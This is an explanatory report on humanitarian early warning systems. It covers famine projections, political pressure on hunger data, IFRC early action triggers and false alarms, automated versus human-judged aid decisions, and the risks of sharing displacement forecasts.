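Lentz and Maxwell combined six studies in which researchers interviewed more than 400 analysts, donors, decision-makers and field workers between 2017 and 2020. Many said they had plenty of information but did not know what to do with it. Some agencies, for example, treated a description of current conditions as a forecast when planning the next year's aid.

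*2020 Hindsight?*, a Tufts University discussion paper by Lentz, Gottlieb and colleagues (2020), describes a series of warnings in East Africa. In 2019 the first rains of the year were late and often poor, which pointed to drought. Forecasters then predicted unusually heavy rain for the second half of the year, and others warned of locusts. All of this happened, followed by COVID-19, which no humanitarian warning system had foreseen. Lentz and colleagues are too generous when they write that none of the information was wrong, since forecasters had expected the first rains to be about normal. Still, it's easy to see why an official with both a drought warning and a flood warning might wait.

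Lentz and colleagues mainly argue that aid is often late because agencies lack a usable plan, though people blame poor information or slow funding. If a project to supply animal fodder takes six months to set up, a warning three months ahead comes too late, however accurate it is. A vaguer warning six months ahead would be more useful. They therefore want agencies to start with the actions they could take, work out how long each takes and how sure they need to be before acting, and only then decide what to forecast.

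The Bangladesh flood plan roughly follows this approach. Lentz and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to apply to a hazard nobody has planned for, and a system that tracks only what existing plans require could miss the next pandemic. Somalia in 2021 also fits the argument poorly, because agencies had planned there and still hesitated.

### Pressure on the numbers

Some of those involved may also have a reason to keep the forecast quiet. *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies* (Maxwell and Hailey, 2020) draws on interviews with 339 people, including government officials, donors, and staff of UN agencies and charities. Nearly all the interviews were about Somalia, South Sudan, north-east Nigeria, Yemen, Ethiopia or Kenya. Governments and armed groups don't want to admit that people are starving under their rule. Donors may be surprised that a crisis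 they have paid to relieve is getting worse, and for aid agencies a famine means that their response has failed.

There are also incentives to raise the alarm. The risk of famine in four countries prompted the US Congress to add 990 million dollars in 2017. The Feinstein International Center, the Tufts institute that published the study, reports that agencies, donors and local leaders also sometimes influence the results, and that political pressure has shut down some analyses.

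The researchers couldn't get visas for Yemen, and no serving Ethiopian official answered their interview requests, so they had to rely on former officials and others for that government's view. Their study is also one of the six that Lentz and Maxwell combined, and Daniel Maxwell co-wrote all three Tufts papers, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. But SEI's *Rooted in local leadership, powered by global solidarity* (2025), which drew on separate interviews about the Red Cross network, reached a similar view, that the challenges are "as political as they are technical".

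The Colombian Red Cross has a plan to provide help within 72 hours to people who flee armed conflict. One of the plan's triggers depends on official documents, such as the minutes of a transitional justice committee. According to IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), pressure from armed groups sometimes delays or suppresses these documents. Armed groups that force people to flee can therefore also prevent the trigger from being met.

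Donors can unintentionally distort agencies' data. *Seeing is Predicting* (Iazzolino, McGeer and Stremlau, 2022) describes a one-day workshop in Oxford in June 2022, where Larissa Fast of the University of Manchester said that donors who distrust agencies' data keep asking for more. She warned that this could lead agencies to inflate their figures, because high numbers attract money. In hunger assessments, however, the evidence suggests that working groups undercount when they are in doubt.

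### How a range of outcomes becomes one number

Even without any pressure, most of the uncertainty in a hunger forecast disappears before a donor sees it. Lentz and colleagues explain that for IPC projections, as at FEWS NET, analysts choose the most likely of several scenarios and estimate how many people would be in each phase if it came true. The analysts start from the latest assessment, which is usually at least two months old by the time it comes out. The map then shows one colour for each district, and the summary gives one total for the country.

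Suppose analysts consider three scenarios:

| Rains | Chance | People who will need food |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 2 million |
| Poor | 30% | 3 million |
| Failed | 20% | 4.5 million |

The most likely scenario is ordinary rain, so the published figure is 2 million, and a newspaper will report that 2 million people face hunger. But the average across the scenarios is 2.8 million, and there is a 50 per cent chance that at least 3 million people will need food, so a donor who pays for 2 million has the same chance of falling at least a million short. If anyone has made a mistake, it is in treating the most likely figure as a good basis for a budget.

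Lentz and colleagues call the projected total probably the most important piece of information the system produces, because it arrives while there is still time to act. It is also among the least transparent. They report that analysts reach it by judgement, without an algorithm, and that there is no good way to check it afterwards. Audits of projections assess the phase but not the number of people. When the IPC's projection for Somalia in spring 2026 proved more than half a million too low, donors could not tell whether analysts had thought an error of that size likely.

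Other caveats also get lost. In mid-2020 a regional working group counted nearly 54 million people in East Africa in immediate need of food. The total left out several countries the group had no information on, so anyone who quoted it as the regional figure understated the problem.

Scores for conflict forecasts can mislead in the same way. Researchers at Uppsala University run ViEWS, which forecasts political violence up to three years ahead. According to Iazzolino and colleagues, it can predict 95 per cent of conflicts at the country level if users accept 40 per cent false alarms. For small grid squares, it catches 45 per cent of conflicts with 80 per cent false alarms. An agency deciding where to put its medical supplies needs the grid-square figures, so quoting only the 95 per cent would mislead it, even though that figure is accurate for whole countries. At the grid-square level, the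 forecasts miss more than half of conflicts, and if 80 per cent is the share of alarms that are false, only one alarm in five is correct.

### Two false alarms in five

In 2022 the IFRC introduced a simplified type of early action plan, with a budget of up to 220,000 Swiss francs, for national societies that found its full plans too demanding. The IFRC's emergency fund and the American Red Cross reviewed the first three years using documents and 36 interviews, all with people in the Red Cross and Red Crescent network. By June 2025, societies had submitted 46 plans, the fund had approved 21, and five had been activated.

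The cold wave in Kazakhstan, the heatwave in Greece and the floods in Nigeria came as forecast, but the floods forecast for Nepal and Djibouti didn't come. In two of the three cases where the hazard came, the activation was much closer to the event than planned, so only one activation in five gave roughly the intended warning.

Five activations for different hazards in different countries are too few to show much about the quality of the forecasts. If each alarm had a 40 per cent chance of being right, there would be nearly a one in three chance of at least three hits in five. If each had an 80 per cent chance, there would be about a one in four chance of three hits or fewer. An agency whose aid prevents losses worth four times its cost needs only one alarm in four to be right to break even, and three out of five is well above that. The late activations are more worrying, because they suggest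 that some planned lead times were unrealistic.

Djibouti's false alarm exposed a delay in funding. The forecast met the trigger on 14 November 2023, and the society notified the IFRC's fund the next day. The money arrived a week later, when staff had nearly finished the work using the society's own funds. IFRC found that societies often got the money too late because of such delays.

The review lists communities' and partners' trust after a false activation as a concern. But the reviewers didn't interview the people in Djibouti or Nepal who had received the warnings, so the review can't show whether anyone trusts the Red Cross less. That probably depends on what people had to do because of the warning. A family that left home or sold its goats may well ignore the next one, while a family that got cash for a flood that never came has lost nothing and has no obvious reason to refuse the next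 payment. For cash plans, donors' trust may therefore be most at risk, and the IFRC does count false activations among the risks to its fund's finances.

Part of the problem is that people expect too much of forecasts. Linda Speight, a flood forecasting researcher at Oxford, told the workshop that the designers of probability forecasts know the forecasts won't always be right, but the people who use them may not. An agency could deal with this by agreeing with its donors before the season on how many false alarms to expect. If everyone has accepted that two alarms in five will be false, a second false alarm needn't make them lose confidence in the forecasts.

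Donors should also check what "reached" means. The five activations reached at least 176,736 people, but 108,217 of them (61 per cent) only saw warnings on social media. The IFRC has no systematic way of measuring whether any of them were better off.

### Automatic triggers and human judgement

Interest in triggers grew after the Somali famine of 2011, when donors waited despite months of warnings. A trigger removes the need for a meeting where someone can ask for another assessment, and it gives ministers who don't want a crisis announced fewer chances to intervene. It also protects the official who releases the money, because following the agreed rule is easier to defend than a personal judgement.

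Lentz and colleagues doubt that models remove politics from aid decisions. Somebody has to decide whether a model should risk missing more crises or raising more false alarms, and that means judging how much different people's suffering matters. They argue that automation may move such decisions to modellers, who are less likely to notice when they are under political pressure. They also repeat American aid officials' warning about "excessive trust" in machine learning, meaning that people accept its results without question. Triggers have so far worked best when designed for a single hazard and a single response. A drought trigger, for example, would have been of little help in East Africa in late 2019.

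In Malawi the insurer's model was wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, which would have been obvious to anyone who had visited the south of the country. Pakistan's 2025 floods are a less clear-cut case. The flooding never met the threshold in the Pakistan Red Crescent's simplified plan for the Kabul River, partly because much of the damage in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the areas the plan covered. A strict trigger therefore released no aid for people who were badly hit.

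In the society's larger plan, by contrast, the forecast worked but the approval procedure got in the way. Conditions met the plan's triggers on the Chenab on 29 August and on the Indus on 31 August, but the IFRC hadn't given final approval, so its fund couldn't pay. The German Red Cross and Germany's foreign ministry had more discretion and were able to fund the work instead.

Few societies have the staff to write a good trigger. Setting the threshold and studying past damage were the hardest parts of the simplified plans, and there was no commonly understood minimum standard for what a trigger had to achieve. Most of these plans took six to 12 months to develop. Approval took another 205 days on average, slightly longer than for full plans. The Malawi Red Cross had avoided full plans for years because it found them too complex. It practised instead with simple triggers and small sums of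 mostly Danish money, which may have been better training.

The IFRC review recommends specifying whether a society may act when the formal trigger hasn't been met, and who decides. When staff doubt an alarm, the question is instead whether the society may hold off, and who decides that. The cost-loss rule suggests treating the two cases very differently.

Suppose a trigger has produced 100 alarms, 60 of them followed by a flood. As before, each payment costs 50 dollars and prevents 200 dollars of losses if the flood comes. Paying every time gains 7,000 dollars per household over the 100 alarms. Now suppose staff veto payments for 20 of the 40 false alarms but also for 10 of the 60 correct ones. The gain falls to 6,500 dollars, even though precision rises from 60 to 71 per cent. Stopping a payment saves 50 dollars if the alarm is false and loses 150 if it is correct, so vetoes are worthwhile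 only if staff are right more than three times in four. Paying without an alarm is worthwhile if they are right more than one time in four.

An agency could therefore let local staff release money fairly freely, within a budget, but require strong and specific evidence to block a payment, such as a river gauge reading that doesn't match the forecast. The agency can only tell whether these overrides help if it records each one, with the reason, before the outcome is known, because people will otherwise remember the time a sceptical officer was right and overlook the other cases.

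Some systems already use a model to decide when to act and leave people to decide who gets help. In the Philippines, a model trained on more than 50 past typhoons predicts how many houses a storm will destroy in each municipality, and early action starts if the number passes a threshold. Neighbourhood committees, which have the most local knowledge, then choose the households.

Agencies disagree on how far to automate decisions based on displacement forecasts. Alexander Kjærum told the Oxford workshop that the Danish Refugee Council had concluded it couldn't use its Foresight model for automated decisions. In a test, the model had predicted that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would displace three million people, less than half the number the UN soon estimated were displaced inside the country alone. Sofia Kyriazi of UNHCR, by contrast, said that Project Jetson in Somalia had allowed partners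 to make partly or fully automated decisions about assistance. The Danish Refugee Council's position seems safer, given how large Foresight's error was in a sudden war.

### Outside review of models

Experts can also check a model for faults before anyone uses it to allocate money. In 2019 OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data published a framework for peer review of predictive models, and updated it in May 2021. Reviewers check whether a model is ready for review, examine it, and report their assessment. They judge its technical quality, ethics and relevance to humanitarian work. The Centre invited outside experts to act as reviewers and modellers to submit their models for a pilot. Because submission was voluntary, a donor can't assume that a model in use has been through the process.

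The third criterion may be the most valuable. A statistician could have approved Malawi's drought model without knowing the kind of maize that farmers were planting. But a review assesses a model on one date, and farming, rivers and phone networks change. The IFRC review sensibly recommends that experts also examine each trigger after it activates, including whether staff could do the work in the time available. That would still leave out triggers that did not activate, which need checking just as much.

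Warning systems can also fail because of their equipment, which a review of the model's equations would not reveal. When an earthquake off Indonesia caused a tsunami in 2018 that killed more than 1,000 people, the warning system's buoys were not working because nobody had maintained them. Its tidal gauges recorded the sea level every 15 minutes, but the wave arrived within ten minutes. Anulekha Nandi of the London School of Economics told the workshop that donors had paid for the system without budgeting enough for its upkeep.

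### Who else can use a displacement forecast

A forecast that 20,000 people will reach a border crossing next month can help an aid agency decide where to send food and tents, but it can also help a government decide where to send border guards. Brunel University's Flee, one of the models discussed at the workshop, simulates where people go when fighting starts and has predicted more than 75 per cent of arrivals at refugee camps. One of its purposes is to study what would happen to refugees if a country closed its border. An agency could use such a result to argue against a closure, but a government could use the same simulation to plan one.

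Several participants asked whether anyone could use the model to follow ethnic minorities. Diana Suleimanova of Brunel replied that it predicts how many people will go where and doesn't make predictions about people with identifiable traits. Her reply answers the fear that the model could track individuals well, but it does less to address the risk at borders, since guards need only a place and a number. A total can also reveal an ethnic group's movements if nearly everyone fleeing a town belongs to that group.

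Paola Vesco, who works on ViEWS, defended publishing forecasts openly. She thought the greater danger was that governments would make up their own, and that a military forecast of violence could help cause the violence. Outsiders can check a published forecast, unlike a secret one, but border forces see it on the same day as aid workers. Agencies could publish national totals and share forecasts for specific routes only with organisations that have agreed how to use them, although that would make the detailed forecasts harder to check.

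Such agreements don't always protect people. Iazzolino and colleagues cite a case that Human Rights Watch documented in 2021. UNHCR had collected personal data on Rohingya refugees and shared it with the government of Bangladesh, which passed it on to Myanmar, the country they had fled. Secrecy has drawbacks too. In Syria, some health organisations refused to share the locations of their clinics because they feared armed forces would bomb them. Fast pointed out that once the locations were public, those forces could no longer claim they didn't know what they were hitting.
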